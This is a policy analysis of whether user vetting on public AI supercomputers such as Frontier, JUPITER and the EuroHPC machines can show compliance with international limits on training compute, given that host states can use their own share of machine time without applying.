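# Host-state control over public AI supercomputers and the limits of user vetting

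## Who owns, runs and uses a public AI supercomputer

A public AI supercomputer is a large computer that one or more governments pay for and open to researchers and firms. Climate scientists, chemists and AI groups apply for time on it. Before applicants get time, staff and referees check who they are, where they work and what nationality they hold (eligibility), and then what they propose to do (project review). These checks together make up user vetting.

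Suppose an international agreement limits the training of the most capable AI models but lets a public research supercomputer keep running because its managers vet the users. Vetting alone would not stop the government that controls the machine from training such a model there. It applies only to people who have to request computing time, and the government may not have to.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which connects researchers and teachers with computing time, data and models from federal agencies, universities and companies. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reported in September that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. NSF announced an operations centre for it on 1 September 2026. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's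 AI Ecosystem*, reported that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner, under an award of $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single portal, coordinate the suppliers and support users. Under NSF's call for proposals, NSF and other federal partners set the centre's goals. NAIRR gives access to many machines, and each may have a different owner and operator.

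Europe's counterpart is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers and places them with computing centres in its member countries. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its board. By March 2026 it had selected 19 AI Factories, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with data facilities and help for firms, and 13 associated sites called Antennas. According to the plans in EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), these sites are due to open gradually during 2026, and the largest Factories will have about 25,000 advanced AI processors each.

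### Training compute and the permitted-use tier

Several proposals for limiting AI cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Because the cap applies to a total, a slower machine can reach it by running for longer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a detailed agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keeps both thresholds in its *Summary* (2026).

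A large public machine reaches those numbers quickly. EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) gives the peak speed of the machine at Jülich, Germany, as up to 80 exaFLOP (80 × 10¹⁸ operations) per second, at 8-bit precision and with a shortcut for matrices that contain many zeros. Training at 16-bit precision without the shortcut would have a peak of about a quarter of that, or 20 exaFLOP per second. If a real job achieved half of this lower peak, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 28 hours. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a 2025 model that Scher and colleagues put at roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take about six days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole of JUPITER for nearly four months. How much a public machine matters therefore depends a good deal on the threshold an agreement sets.

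Under an agreement that limits frontier AI training, a permitted-use tier is a class of declared facilities (those a state has reported) that may keep running for stated purposes, such as scientific computing. Scher and Thiergart set out the underlying idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), where they look for methods that would let computers continue permitted activities but not large training runs. One such method is to re-run part of a declared job to confirm that it happened as stated.

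The permitted-use tier is only a proposal, and not every proposal includes one. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and its list of examples includes "every supercomputer". It allows a technical body to authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, but these apply to an activity, whereas a permitted-use tier would apply to a facility.

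No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to contain such a tier. The closest are recent and limited. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports the outcome of the two presidents' September meeting. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed on such guardrails in November, and *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes a declaration by the United States and nine other countries against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. None of these agreements, as reported, caps training compute or lists facilities that may keep running.

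### Four roles on two machines

This report distinguishes four roles. The owner has legal title to the machine. The host state is the government that has the machine on its territory and owns it, funds it or controls the body that runs it. The operator is the laboratory or computing centre whose staff run the machine, hold the administrator accounts and keep the records. An outside applicant is a researcher, firm or institution that must apply for time on the machine.

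The US government is both the owner and the host state of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Department of Energy ordered the machine from Cray in 2019 under a contract that Oak Ridge Today valued at more than $600 million. The operator is the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), a part of the laboratory. A contractor, UT-Battelle, manages the laboratory for the Department, according to the title page of the *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* by Asthagiri, Barker and colleagues (2025). The people who run Frontier therefore work for a contractor to the host state. OLCF's *Frontier (HPE Cray EX) Exascale Supercomputer* lists AI, modelling and simulation among the workloads the machine was designed for.

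The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking owns all of JUPITER but paid for only half. The German federal research ministry and the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each, and Forschungszentrum Jülich (2025) lists both as procurers alongside the Joint Undertaking. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which is part of Forschungszentrum Jülich, installs and operates the machine, according to Helmholtz's *JUPITER*. Germany therefore hosts JUPITER but does not own it. Unlike Frontier, JUPITER has a joint owner with its own interest in how the machine is used, but the staff who run it are in Germany and work for a German institution.

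Governments can also apply for time as outside users. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lists public authorities as eligible for the Union's share of computing time, and one of Frontier's programmes is open to scientists at national laboratories. A ministry that applies this way is vetted like any other applicant, so the difficulty is with ministries that can use the machine without applying.

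### From application to usage record

OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* describes three main ways for a university researcher to get time on Frontier. INCITE issues one call a year and makes large awards for very large computations. The Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), also annual, serves work close to the Department's energy mission, national emergencies and "special situations of interest to the Department". Director's Discretion takes applications all year, mainly from people preparing their software for the machine. Frontier is made up of 9,408 computers, called nodes, so a typical discretionary award of 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours equals about two hours on the whole machine.

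After the science is approved, the laboratory's export-control office examines whether the project will use or produce sensitive or proprietary data, the project leader goes through a personnel system, and the leader's institution signs a user agreement with UT-Battelle. The project receives its allocation only after these steps. Everyone on the project, including the leader, must still apply for an account, and approval for foreign nationals takes 15 to 35 days.

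EuroHPC's calls limit eligibility mainly by location. Applicants must be established in an EU member state or in a country associated with certain EU programmes. The depth of review varies with the request. EuroHPC JU allows six months of peer review for extreme-scale projects, four for regular ones and one for AI and data-intensive science. ACCESS, an American programme that allocates time on research machines, also requires more for larger requests, from an abstract for a small trial to a ten-page proposal and a panel for the largest projects (NJEdge, 2026). This is a sensible way to ration a scarce resource, and it puts the most scrutiny on the requests that could do the most harm.

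Once the chemist has an account, they submit a job, which consists of a program and a request for a set number of nodes and hours. The job waits in a queue and then runs, and its recorded usage counts against the award. The project ends with a final report.

| Step | Who decides | Who could act without it |
|---|---|---|
| Application and eligibility check | Oak Ridge's export-control and personnel staff; on JUPITER, the EuroHPC JU for its own calls | The operator's staff, who have accounts already |
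| Project review | The programme's reviewers, or for discretionary time a council at OLCF with independent referees | The host state, for any time it allots under its own rules |
| Award | The programme; on JUPITER, the EuroHPC JU jointly with the Gauss Centre, an alliance of German computing centres | The host state, again within its own share; the operator, for tests and maintenance |
| Account | The project leader and the operator | An administrator, who can create an account directly |
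| Job queue | The scheduler, under priorities that the operator enters | An administrator, who can reserve nodes or start a program outside the queue |
| Usage record | The operator, whose software writes it automatically | An administrator, who can switch off or alter the record |

Administrators appear so often in the right-hand column because an administrator account on any large shared computer has permission to do nearly everything, including adding and removing users, reading and changing files, installing software and starting programs on any node. Administrators also write the rules about priority, job size and reserved time that govern the scheduler, the program that decides which job runs next and on which nodes. Usage logs record which account ran a job, for which project, on how many nodes and for how long, but they do not normally show what the job computed. A month of protein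 modelling and a month of language-model training can leave very similar entries if the user has given them similar labels.

The operator controls all three, and needs that control to clear a stuck job or repair a damaged file system at night. But it also means that the records of a public supercomputer are only as trustworthy as the operator, unless someone else holds a copy or has an independent measurement to compare them with.

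### A deceiving user and a directing state

A user can deceive the operator. A firm might describe a language-model run as protein research, or a researcher might claim a false affiliation to get round a nationality rule. The operator has several chances to notice during the steps above. Referees may see that the number of nodes does not fit the science, a personnel check may expose the false affiliation, and the usage record may show a job much larger than the project needs. Supercomputing centres built user vetting to catch such deception as well as to share out time fairly. Vetting probably works fairly well against large training runs, partly because most awards are too small for them. Two hours of Frontier, for example, falls well short of 10²⁴ FLOP.

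A state can also direct the operator. A ministry could tell the laboratory to set the machine aside for a national project. Administrators would then reserve the nodes, create accounts for the project's staff and, if the ministry insisted, keep the jobs out of the usage logs. Nobody would have lied to the operator, and every vetting file on outside applicants could be accurate, because the training run would never have gone through vetting. This does not imply that the American or German government has done this with Frontier or JUPITER, but accurate vetting files would not show whether either had.

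The draft by Scher and colleagues covers both risks in a single article, in which each state promises not to conduct training runs above the thresholds and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them. User vetting helps a state enforce the ban on others in its jurisdiction, but it gives other states no evidence that the government itself is complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) assumes that one party is actively trying to hide unauthorised training or data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns devices that could report verifiable facts about what a chip has done, says that checking data centres that governments use for AI development could matter even more than checking commercial ones.

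Most designs for an agreement therefore put inspectors inside the facility, as nuclear and chemical treaties already do at some state-run plants. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only two include know-your-customer checks, under which a computing provider confirms who its customers are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors, cameras and measurements on the chips to be technically sufficient inside monitored facilities, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. In their account, the operator is the one who can cut the power from a single point, but the operator of a public supercomputer may answer to the government under suspicion. Their analysis also leaves out legal and sovereignty obstacles, which may well be harder to overcome than the technical ones when a state runs the machine.

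## Whom the access rules bind and who can change them

A government that wants its supercomputer in a permitted-use tier will probably offer its access rules as evidence. The rules are detailed and public, so other states can read them without visiting the site. How far they limit the government depends on who must comply with them, who judges compliance, what happens after a violation, and who can amend them.

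In September 2025 the allocation programme ACCESS (2025) announced a change to its eligibility policy. Project leaders must belong to a US-based institution. Both leaders and users must register with an email address from the institution they name, which rules out Gmail and Yahoo accounts.

Researchers have to comply with the ACCESS rule, and ACCESS decides whether they have. It does not process requests that break the rule, whether for new projects or for extensions, transfers or supplements to existing ones. It left existing allocations alone, at least for the time being. ACCESS made the rule change itself, to match NSF guidance on meeting federal funding requirements.

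An agreement on AI training would have to include the host state among those it binds. Someone outside the state's control would have to decide whether it had complied. A breach would need to have consequences for the state, and the state could not be free to amend the rule alone. None of the American or European rules below meets all of these conditions, though the European ones come closer.

### Eligibility and review in NAIRR

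NAIRR accepts requests from US-based researchers and educators. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists eligible institutions, including universities, non-profit organisations, state, local and tribal agencies, and start-ups and small businesses that hold federal grants. It also lists federal agencies and federally funded research and development centres, and Oak Ridge is one of these centres. The suppliers of individual machines may have their own eligibility rules, which NAIRR considers when it matches a project with a machine.

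Applicants describe their project in at most three pages. The NAIRR Pilot instructions for the first call warn them to leave out proprietary information, because staff from several participating sites will read the request. That call favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a computing centre at another national laboratory, posted a version of the call as ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. Under that version, applicants who submitted by the 15th of the month received a decision by the end of the month, and successful projects ran for twelve months.

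Most of this seems to have survived as NAIRR becomes permanent. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a guide for applicants from the grants website Granted AI, lists the same eligible institutions and describes the same three-page application. According to the guide, reviewers have until the end of the following month, and there is now also a start-up award of about three months.

Federal agencies are on the eligibility list, so NAIRR vets parts of the government, but only when they apply. The Department of Energy does not need NAIRR to use a machine it owns, and nothing in the eligibility rule requires it to apply.

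The same government holds most of the power to amend the rules. According to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, NSF established the pilot with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The partners may have some say over the terms for the resources they supply. They have no obvious role in a federal project on a federal machine, and other governments have no role.

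### The vetting clauses of the Genesis Mission order

The Department of Energy's own machines come under a newer order, Executive Order 14363, which the US President signed on 24 November 2025. Published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), it directs the Secretary of Energy to set up and run an "American Science and Security Platform" for research with AI. The platform brings together the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems, and must support "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference".

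Section 5(c) deals with vetting. It opens with collaboration between agencies and external partners that have advanced AI, data, computing power or scientific expertise, and then gives the Secretary four tasks "to facilitate these collaborations". Two of the tasks concern access:

- Section 5(c)(iii) requires "uniform and stringent" data-access processes and cybersecurity standards for "non-Federal collaborators" who use the datasets, models and computers.
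- Section 5(c)(iv) requires procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators" who seek access to the Mission's resources, including the platform.

In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the order requires strong vetting for external users. On that reading, the vetting requirement does not cover federal staff.

There is a fair case for reading (iv) to cover federal users too. The drafters wrote "non-Federal" in (iii) but not in (iv), and lawyers often treat such a difference as deliberate. The order also directs federal agencies to use the platform, so the ordinary meaning of its "users" would include their staff. The opening of Section 5(c) supports the narrower reading, since all four tasks are meant to help collaboration with outsiders. The wording is ambiguous, and the Secretary could reasonably write procedures that cover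 everybody.

If the wider reading is correct, every federal scientist on the platform needs a background check and a personal authorisation. This vetting would be useful because it would make it harder for one employee to misuse the machine and would produce a list of people whom an inspector could later interview. But it would still check only people. If the Secretary decided to train a very large model on Frontier, the staff assigned to the job would pass easily, because the Department would have chosen them for it. Section 5(c)(iv) gives nobody the task of reviewing the Secretary's choice of purpose.

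Section 4, which governs what the Platform is used for, gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. The President's science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and coordinate an expanded version with other agencies. Under Section 4(c), agencies taking part in the Mission "shall use the Platform" for research aligned with the expanded list, within the law and their budgets. The Secretary reviews the list every year in consultation with the adviser and the other agencies.

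The government does face a formal purpose limit, since an agency whose work matches none of the challenges has no mandate under Section 4(c). But the limit is weak for an agreement on AI training, because the government's own officials write the list of challenges and can lengthen it, and the fields are broad. Model training is also one of the platform's purposes. Section 3(a) calls for foundation models (large models that can serve many tasks) across the scientific fields covered, and for AI agents that automate research. A training run well above 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore comply fully with the order.

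Nobody outside the government could use the order to enforce even this limit. Under Section 7(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party against the United States", so neither a foreign government nor a chemist who lost machine time to a federal project could rely on it in court. Executive orders routinely carry such a clause, so it is no sign of bad faith, and it does not prevent lawsuits under other laws. Section 7(a) preserves the authority that departments already have by law. If the Department of Energy could set Frontier aside for its own work before November 2025, the order did not take that power away.

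The access rules are also easy to change. A president can change or revoke an executive order by signing another one. The Secretary can rewrite the vetting procedures without a new order, as long as they still meet the existing order's general standard.

### Peer review on EuroHPC machines

In Europe a host state has less control over the rules. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking works under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), issued by the Council of the European Union, which is made up of ministers from all the member states. Article 16(2) leaves the general access conditions to the Joint Undertaking's Governing Board, where the Union and the participating states have seats, so Germany, for example, cannot write the conditions for JUPITER on its own.

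Eligibility depends on how a machine was funded. For machines that the Joint Undertaking acquired under a 2018 regulation, applicants must be based in a member state or in a country associated with Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme. For machines acquired after 2020, the association must be with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. British applicants therefore kept access to several of the older machines after Brexit, as EuroHPC JU explains. Article 16(5) also lets the Board admit international organisations and applicants from any other country in justified cases, taking the Union's interests into account.

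Article 17(6) requires allocation to be based on "a fair and transparent peer review process", which the Board defines and which follows open calls for applications. The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), which had reviewed proposals for supercomputer time since 2010, initially ran this process for the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which took it over at the end of 2022. The peer-review rule does not apply to commercial customers. They pay market prices, and Article 18 limits them to 20% of the Union's time.

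Article 17(7) requires users who receive free computing time to follow open-science rules and share what they learn, unless they are smaller firms working on private innovation. This duty gives outsiders slightly more information than an American award does, and a secret training run would be hard to reconcile with it.

The weakness of these rules is that Article 17 covers only the Union's share of access time. That share is proportional to the Union's contribution to the cost, and it cannot exceed 50% on the largest machines or 35% on mid-range ones. The rest goes to the host state, or to the group of states that host the machine together. The Joint Undertaking paid for half of JUPITER, so peer review under Article 17(6) applies to at most half of that machine's time. The Board's duty to monitor use, in Article 17(11), also covers only the Union's share. Germany may review projects in its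 own half just as strictly, but under its own rules, which it can change.

Peer review is only "a guiding principle" even within the Union's share, and the same article makes exceptions for strategic projects, emergencies, security and defence. Articles 16 to 18 set no penalty for a user who departs from the approved project, so any sanction has to come from the Board's conditions or the individual call.

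| Rule | Who must comply | Who decides | What follows a breach | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR eligibility and review | Applicants, including federal agencies that apply | Reviewers from participating sites; suppliers may add conditions for their own machines | No award | NSF and its partners |
| ACCESS eligibility | Project leaders and users | ACCESS | ACCESS does not process the request | ACCESS, in line with NSF guidance |
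| Genesis Mission order, Section 5(c) | Outside collaborators and, on the wider reading, federal staff | The Secretary of Energy | No access; outsiders gain no right to sue under the order | The President; for the procedures, the Secretary |
| EuroHPC peer review, Article 17(6) | Applicants for free time in the Union's share | EuroHPC JU, with independent experts | No award; further sanctions depend on the conditions of access | The Governing Board for the process; the Council for the Regulation |
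| EuroHPC purpose clause, Article 16(1) | Users of the whole machine, apparently including the host state | The clause names nobody | The clause sets no penalty | The Council, on a Commission proposal and after consulting Parliament |

The purpose clause in the last row is the only rule here that seems to apply to a host state's own projects. The Council changed it in January 2026.

### How the EU removed the civilian-use clause

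As adopted in 2021, Article 16(1) opened EuroHPC supercomputers to public and private users and provided that their use "shall focus on civilian applications". Article 17 deals with the Union's share of access time, but Article 16 deals with use of the machines in general. Its civilian-use clause, as worded, therefore also covered the host state's share, which the host allots under its own rules.

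The Regulation's civilian "focus" clause left room for military work and set no percentage for either use. The clause also began with a reservation for Article 17(9), which already allowed the Union to request direct access for security and defence. Recital 50 accepted cybersecurity applications with both civilian and military uses. EU lawmakers could have used stricter wording, such as the "exclusive focus on civil applications" that Horizon Europe's rules require.

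On 15 July 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Regulation, mainly to provide for AI Gigafactories, much larger facilities for training and running AI models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note on the negotiations, puts each at more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, over four times as many as in the largest AI Factory, and a cost of €3–5 billion. The Commission's explanatory memorandum covered the change to Article 16(1) in one sentence. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), the amendment would allow the machines to be used "for civilian and security applications".

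The draft article left out the civilian phrase without adding those words or any others in its place. This matters to anyone relying on the memorandum, because a clause allowing "civilian and security applications" would still have listed the permitted uses, while the draft article had no such list. The memorandum also does not define "security". The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered the amendments narrowly targeted.

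The legal basis of the Joint Undertaking lets the Council decide after consulting the European Parliament, whose opinion does not bind it. The Council's research working party met six times between July and November 2025. By 22 September its working draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), already omitted the civilian phrase. The November note lists the main changes the working party had made to the Commission's proposal, on matters such as procurement, the quantum budget and the participation of foreign companies. The civilian clause is not among them, as one would expect, since the working party had kept the Commission's deletion.

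In its opinion of 17 December, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), the European Parliament asked for many changes, including easier access for small firms and attention to energy and water use. It left the Commission's version of Article 16(1) as it was and did not ask for the civilian wording to be restored.

The Council of the European Union adopted the amendment, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), on 16 January 2026, and it took effect four days later. Under it, EuroHPC supercomputers are open to public and private users. Except on machines built for industry, their use must be "primarily" for publicly funded research and innovation, public sector applications and private innovation by smaller firms. The rules therefore still place some limit on purpose, but "public sector applications" could cover most of what a ministry might want to run.

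Other parts of the amendment refer to security directly. Article 3(3) now lists "security-use needs" among the needs that EuroHPC-supported systems should address. For AI Gigafactories, Article 12b(14)(c) requires the Governing Board to set specific rules on the Union's time for security-related projects, a requirement that was not in the Commission's draft. The final preamble, however, drops the draft's list of sectors that need large computers, which had included defence. None of its 21 recitals explains why the civilian wording was removed.

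### Defence funding and the limits of the evidence

The previous month, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (19 December 2025) opened several EU funding programmes to more defence-related investment. Recital 4 states the aim that AI Gigafactories "should become key infrastructure" for expanding the use of AI in defence technologies. Recital 14 lists defence among the fields where the next generation of models will need extensive computing infrastructure. The Digital Europe Programme helps pay for EuroHPC machines, and the regulation's articles add to its objectives both support for dual-use projects (those with civilian and military applications) and the deployment and operation of AI Factories and Gigafactories.

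The same law was more careful with Horizon Europe. It kept the civil-only rule but made an exception for the Accelerator, which funds young companies, and required the Commission to monitor the exception. The Council could have made a similar exception for EuroHPC and kept the civilian clause for everything else. Instead, it removed the clause altogether, which gives outside states less to rely on.

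The amendment widened what the law permits, but none of this shows that anyone has used JUPITER or another EuroHPC machine for military work. The December law's passages on defence are mainly about AI Gigafactories, a different class of facility from the existing supercomputers. They also appear in recitals, which explain a law's aims but do not by themselves create duties. The drafters may have wanted to bring EuroHPC into line with the new funding rules, with no particular project in mind.

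The old clause would not have stopped a large training run either, because a general-purpose language model is a civilian application, whatever its size. The 2026 amendment goes further and allows free Union time, through an open competition, for projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". A state could therefore respect a limit on military use while exceeding a limit on training compute.

Removing the civilian clause took six months from proposal to adoption. No host state could have removed it alone, because the Commission had to propose the change and enough of the other governments had to agree. That process gives much more protection than an executive order does. But the governments that agreed include those that host the machines, and states outside the EU had no vote. If the United States and China had accepted EuroHPC machines into a permitted-use tier in June 2025 partly because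 of the clause, that reason would have disappeared by late January 2026 without anyone breaking a rule.

Under Recital 50 of the 2021 EuroHPC Regulation, use of the machines "should also respect international agreements concluded by the Union". The recital alone would not help another state much, but the EU treaties make such agreements binding on the Union's institutions and member states. If the Union joined an agreement on AI training, the Council could not release a host state from it by amending the Regulation.

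### What vetting files can show

User vetting helps a host state keep ineligible people and unsuitable projects off its machine. ACCESS, for instance, requires applicants to have a working email address at their institution, which makes a false affiliation harder to maintain.

Vetting also leaves a record of each approved project's leader, institution, stated purpose and award size. EuroHPC users submit a report as well and, in most cases, openly publish what they learned. If a project later turned out to have trained a prohibited model, investigators would know whom to question and what that person had told the reviewers.

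The vetting record covers only those who applied for access. The files for the European Union's half of JUPITER would look the same whether Germany had used its own half for climate models or for a frontier language model. Stricter vetting, such as more referees or deeper background checks, would make the files on applicants more reliable but would not add a file on the host state's own project.

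With the files, another state could at most subtract the node-hours awarded to vetted projects from the machine's total capacity. Frontier's 9,408 nodes could supply about 82 million node-hours in a year without interruption. If vetted projects were awarded 60 million and used them all, about 22 million would remain. Repairs, tests and idle nodes would explain part of the remainder, and the government's own work might explain the rest. To determine how much each accounted for, the other state would need the operator's usage records. For Frontier, a contractor to the host state keeps those records.

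## How a host state can use the machine without applying

In the Frontier example above, about 22 million node-hours a year were left over after the vetted projects had used theirs. The government's own work could account for many of those hours without anyone breaking a rule. European law sets aside part of every EuroHPC machine for the host state and lets the EU hand out time without a call for applications in special cases. In the United States, the Department of Energy decides how to divide Frontier's time and could take the machine out of public use.

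### The host's share of a EuroHPC machine

The Union's share of time on a EuroHPC machine is capped, so the host side always has at least 50% of the time on a large machine and at least 65% on a mid-range one. If the Union pays less than the maximum, the host's share grows. Under Article 17(4) of the 2021 Regulation, states that host a machine together agree among themselves how to split their time.

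LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland hosted jointly by a group of countries, shows how such a split works. *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures* (Axner, 2021), a set of slides for Swedish users, gave the Joint Undertaking's share as 50% and Sweden's as 3.5%. The slides put Sweden's share at about 20 petaFLOP (20 × 10¹⁵ operations) per second, more than all of Dardel, a Swedish national supercomputer. Swedish researchers applied for this time through calls run by SNIC, then the national body for research computing.

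Sweden therefore vetted the users of its share, and other host states may well do the same. But Article 17(4) sets no procedure, so a state could hold open calls, give blocks of time to its universities, or assign its entire share to one ministry's project.

A host with half of a machine's time could use half the nodes all year or all the nodes for six months, if the hosting agreement and the schedule allow it. Article 10 leaves the method of counting access time to that agreement, which the Joint Undertaking concludes with each operator. Both arrangements supply the same number of operations, but a training run would finish sooner under the second. Other users would notice, however, because the machine would be closed to them for half the year.

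#### AI Factories

The original Regulation had no rules for AI Factories. The *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (Council of the European Union, 2024) added them, and in July EuroHPC JU (2024) announced that it had entered into force. The 2024 amendment created a class of "AI-optimised" supercomputers, which the Joint Undertaking owns, and placed them under the 50% cap. The January 2026 amendment removed the civilian-applications clause but left Article 17 unchanged, so a state that hosts an AI Factory's supercomputer still has at least half of the machine's time.

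The 2024 amendment also made AI training the main purpose of these machines. Under Article 16(1a), operators of AI-optimised supercomputers, and of older machines upgraded for AI, must use them "primarily" to develop, test and validate large general-purpose models and new AI applications. An existing centre can become an AI Factory only if it shows that its machine has enough computing power to train such models. A host state that trained a large language model in its own share of machine time would be using the machine for its legal purpose. That may be good industrial policy, but it makes an AI Factory an awkward candidate for a tier meant for scientific computing.

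One provision, Article 16(2a), does restrict the content of the work, admitting only proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with Union values. The Governing Board sets these special conditions in accordance with Article 17, so they probably bind only users of the Union's share. Even if they also bound the host state, a very large model could meet them and still exceed an international limit on training compute.

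The machine can also grow. The 2021 rules allowed one upgrade per machine and limited the upgrade's cost to 30% of the original purchase price. The 2024 amendment dropped both limits and listed greater AI capability among the reasons for upgrading. A state could declare a machine under an agreement, keep the same percentage of its time, and a few years later get several times as much computing from that share.

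#### Gigafactories and national machines with a EuroHPC seal

Computing time is divided differently at the planned AI Gigafactories, where a consortium of companies and other bodies will pay most of the cost. Under Article 12b, which the Council of the European Union added in January 2026, the Union pays up to 17% of the investment in computing equipment and the participating states at least match it. The Union and the states each receive time in proportion to what they pay. A host state that only matched the Union would therefore have about 17% of the time, a much smaller share than on an AI Factory, but the facility would be far bigger. The state could also pay for a larger share from the start, or buy more time from the consortium as a customer.

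The same article created the "EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal" for supercomputers that the Joint Undertaking does not help to finance. A member state can buy such a machine with its own money or with certain EU funds that it administers, and ask the Joint Undertaking for the seal. The Joint Undertaking must award it if the machine performs at least as well as an existing EuroHPC supercomputer, and must connect the machine to the European network. The state may offer the Joint Undertaking computing time on the machine but does not have to. Anyone drawing up a list of acceptable facilities should therefore not take the EuroHPC name to mean that the Union controls half of a machine's computing time.

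| Kind of machine | Union's share of the time | What the host state has |
|---|---|---|
| Largest machines, including AI-optimised ones | Up to 50%, in proportion to what it paid | At least 50%, divided by agreement if several states host it |
| Mid-range machines | Up to 35%, in proportion to what it paid | At least 65%, divided in the same way |
| AI Gigafactories | In proportion to its payment of up to 17% of the computing equipment | A share in proportion to its own payment; the consortium has the rest |
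| National machines with a EuroHPC seal | None, unless the state offers some | All the time it does not offer |

Under Article 12b(10), a member state can also transfer time on a EuroHPC machine to the Joint Undertaking for an agreed period. The transferred time counts as Union time and goes mainly to start-ups and small firms. This would bring more of the machine under the Union's access rules. A government that wanted its machine in a permitted-use tier could offer a transfer as a concession, although transfers are voluntary and can be temporary.

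### Strategic, emergency and defence access

Even the Union's half is not entirely open to competition, because Article 17(8) lets the Governing Board write separate rules for projects that the Union considers strategic. The Board has used this power for Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital model of the planet.

*Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) describes the procedure. The project asked for time on 1 October 2024. The Joint Undertaking's Executive Director checked whether the request was relevant, the Commission confirmed that the project was strategic, and the Director then assessed the request on technical criteria. The Board endorsed the result on 27 November. Without competing in a call, the project received 5% of the Joint Undertaking's time on each of five machines, including LUMI and JUPITER, until the end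 of 2026.

That 5% was half of the 10% of the Joint Undertaking's time that the rules allow for all strategic projects together. Destination Earth may also use the other half until another strategic project claims it. The Board can reduce the allocation if the project does not use its time. A further decision, listed in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* in October 2026, gives the project time for 2027 and 2028.

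This is a lawful, public and fairly careful way of giving time to a climate project. Three bodies looked at the request, and the decision lists the machines and percentages, so another state could subtract the project's time from the total. But officials judge whether the work matters to the Union, without peer review in open competition, and a host state could propose a language-model project by this route as easily as a climate project.

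Article 17(9) is broader. When the Union asks, the Executive Director must grant "direct access" to the machines for health, climate and other emergencies, for crisis management, and for cases that the Union considers essential to its "security and defence". The provision sets no maximum percentage or time limit, though the Governing Board defines the practical conditions and could include both.

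A host state cannot invoke Article 17(9) itself, because the request has to come from the EU. A German ministry that wanted more of JUPITER than Germany's own share would first have to persuade the EU that its case was essential. This gives other member states' governments some protection. It gives less to a government outside the EU, which would have no part in the decision and might be the reason for the security request.

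It is also uncertain whether the paragraph covers all of the supercomputers' time or only the Union's share. The second seems more likely, because the title of Article 17 concerns the allocation of the Union's access time and the host states have paid for the rest, although the paragraph itself refers to direct access to "the EuroHPC supercomputers". If so, a host state keeps its own share whatever the Union requests, and the Union can put a defence project into the half that is normally subject to peer review.

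There appears to be no public record of anyone using Article 17(9). No decision that EuroHPC JU listed between July and November 2026 mentions direct access, security or defence in its title. This is only weak evidence that the article has not been used, because the Executive Director grants this kind of access, so there may be no Board decision to list, and a defence request might well stay unpublished.

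### How the US Department of Energy divides Frontier

No foreign or joint owner has a reserved share of Frontier's time. The Department of Energy divides the time, under its own policy, among the three programmes described earlier. In recent years INCITE has had about 60%, and ALCC and the director's discretionary programme about 20% each.

The government has more say in some programmes than in others. The computing facilities at Oak Ridge and Argonne run INCITE together and rely on outside reviewers, who would probably notice a proposal to train a frontier model. The Department runs ALCC and chooses projects partly for their value to its mission, while the laboratory awards discretionary time. In these last two channels, which account for about 40% of Frontier's time, the owner or its contractor picks projects according to its own priorities.

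All three channels technically involve an application. A scientist at Oak Ridge must apply for discretionary time, and the laboratory's council and its referees review the request. The problem for an outside state is that the applicant, the reviewers and the machine's owner may all answer to the same department.

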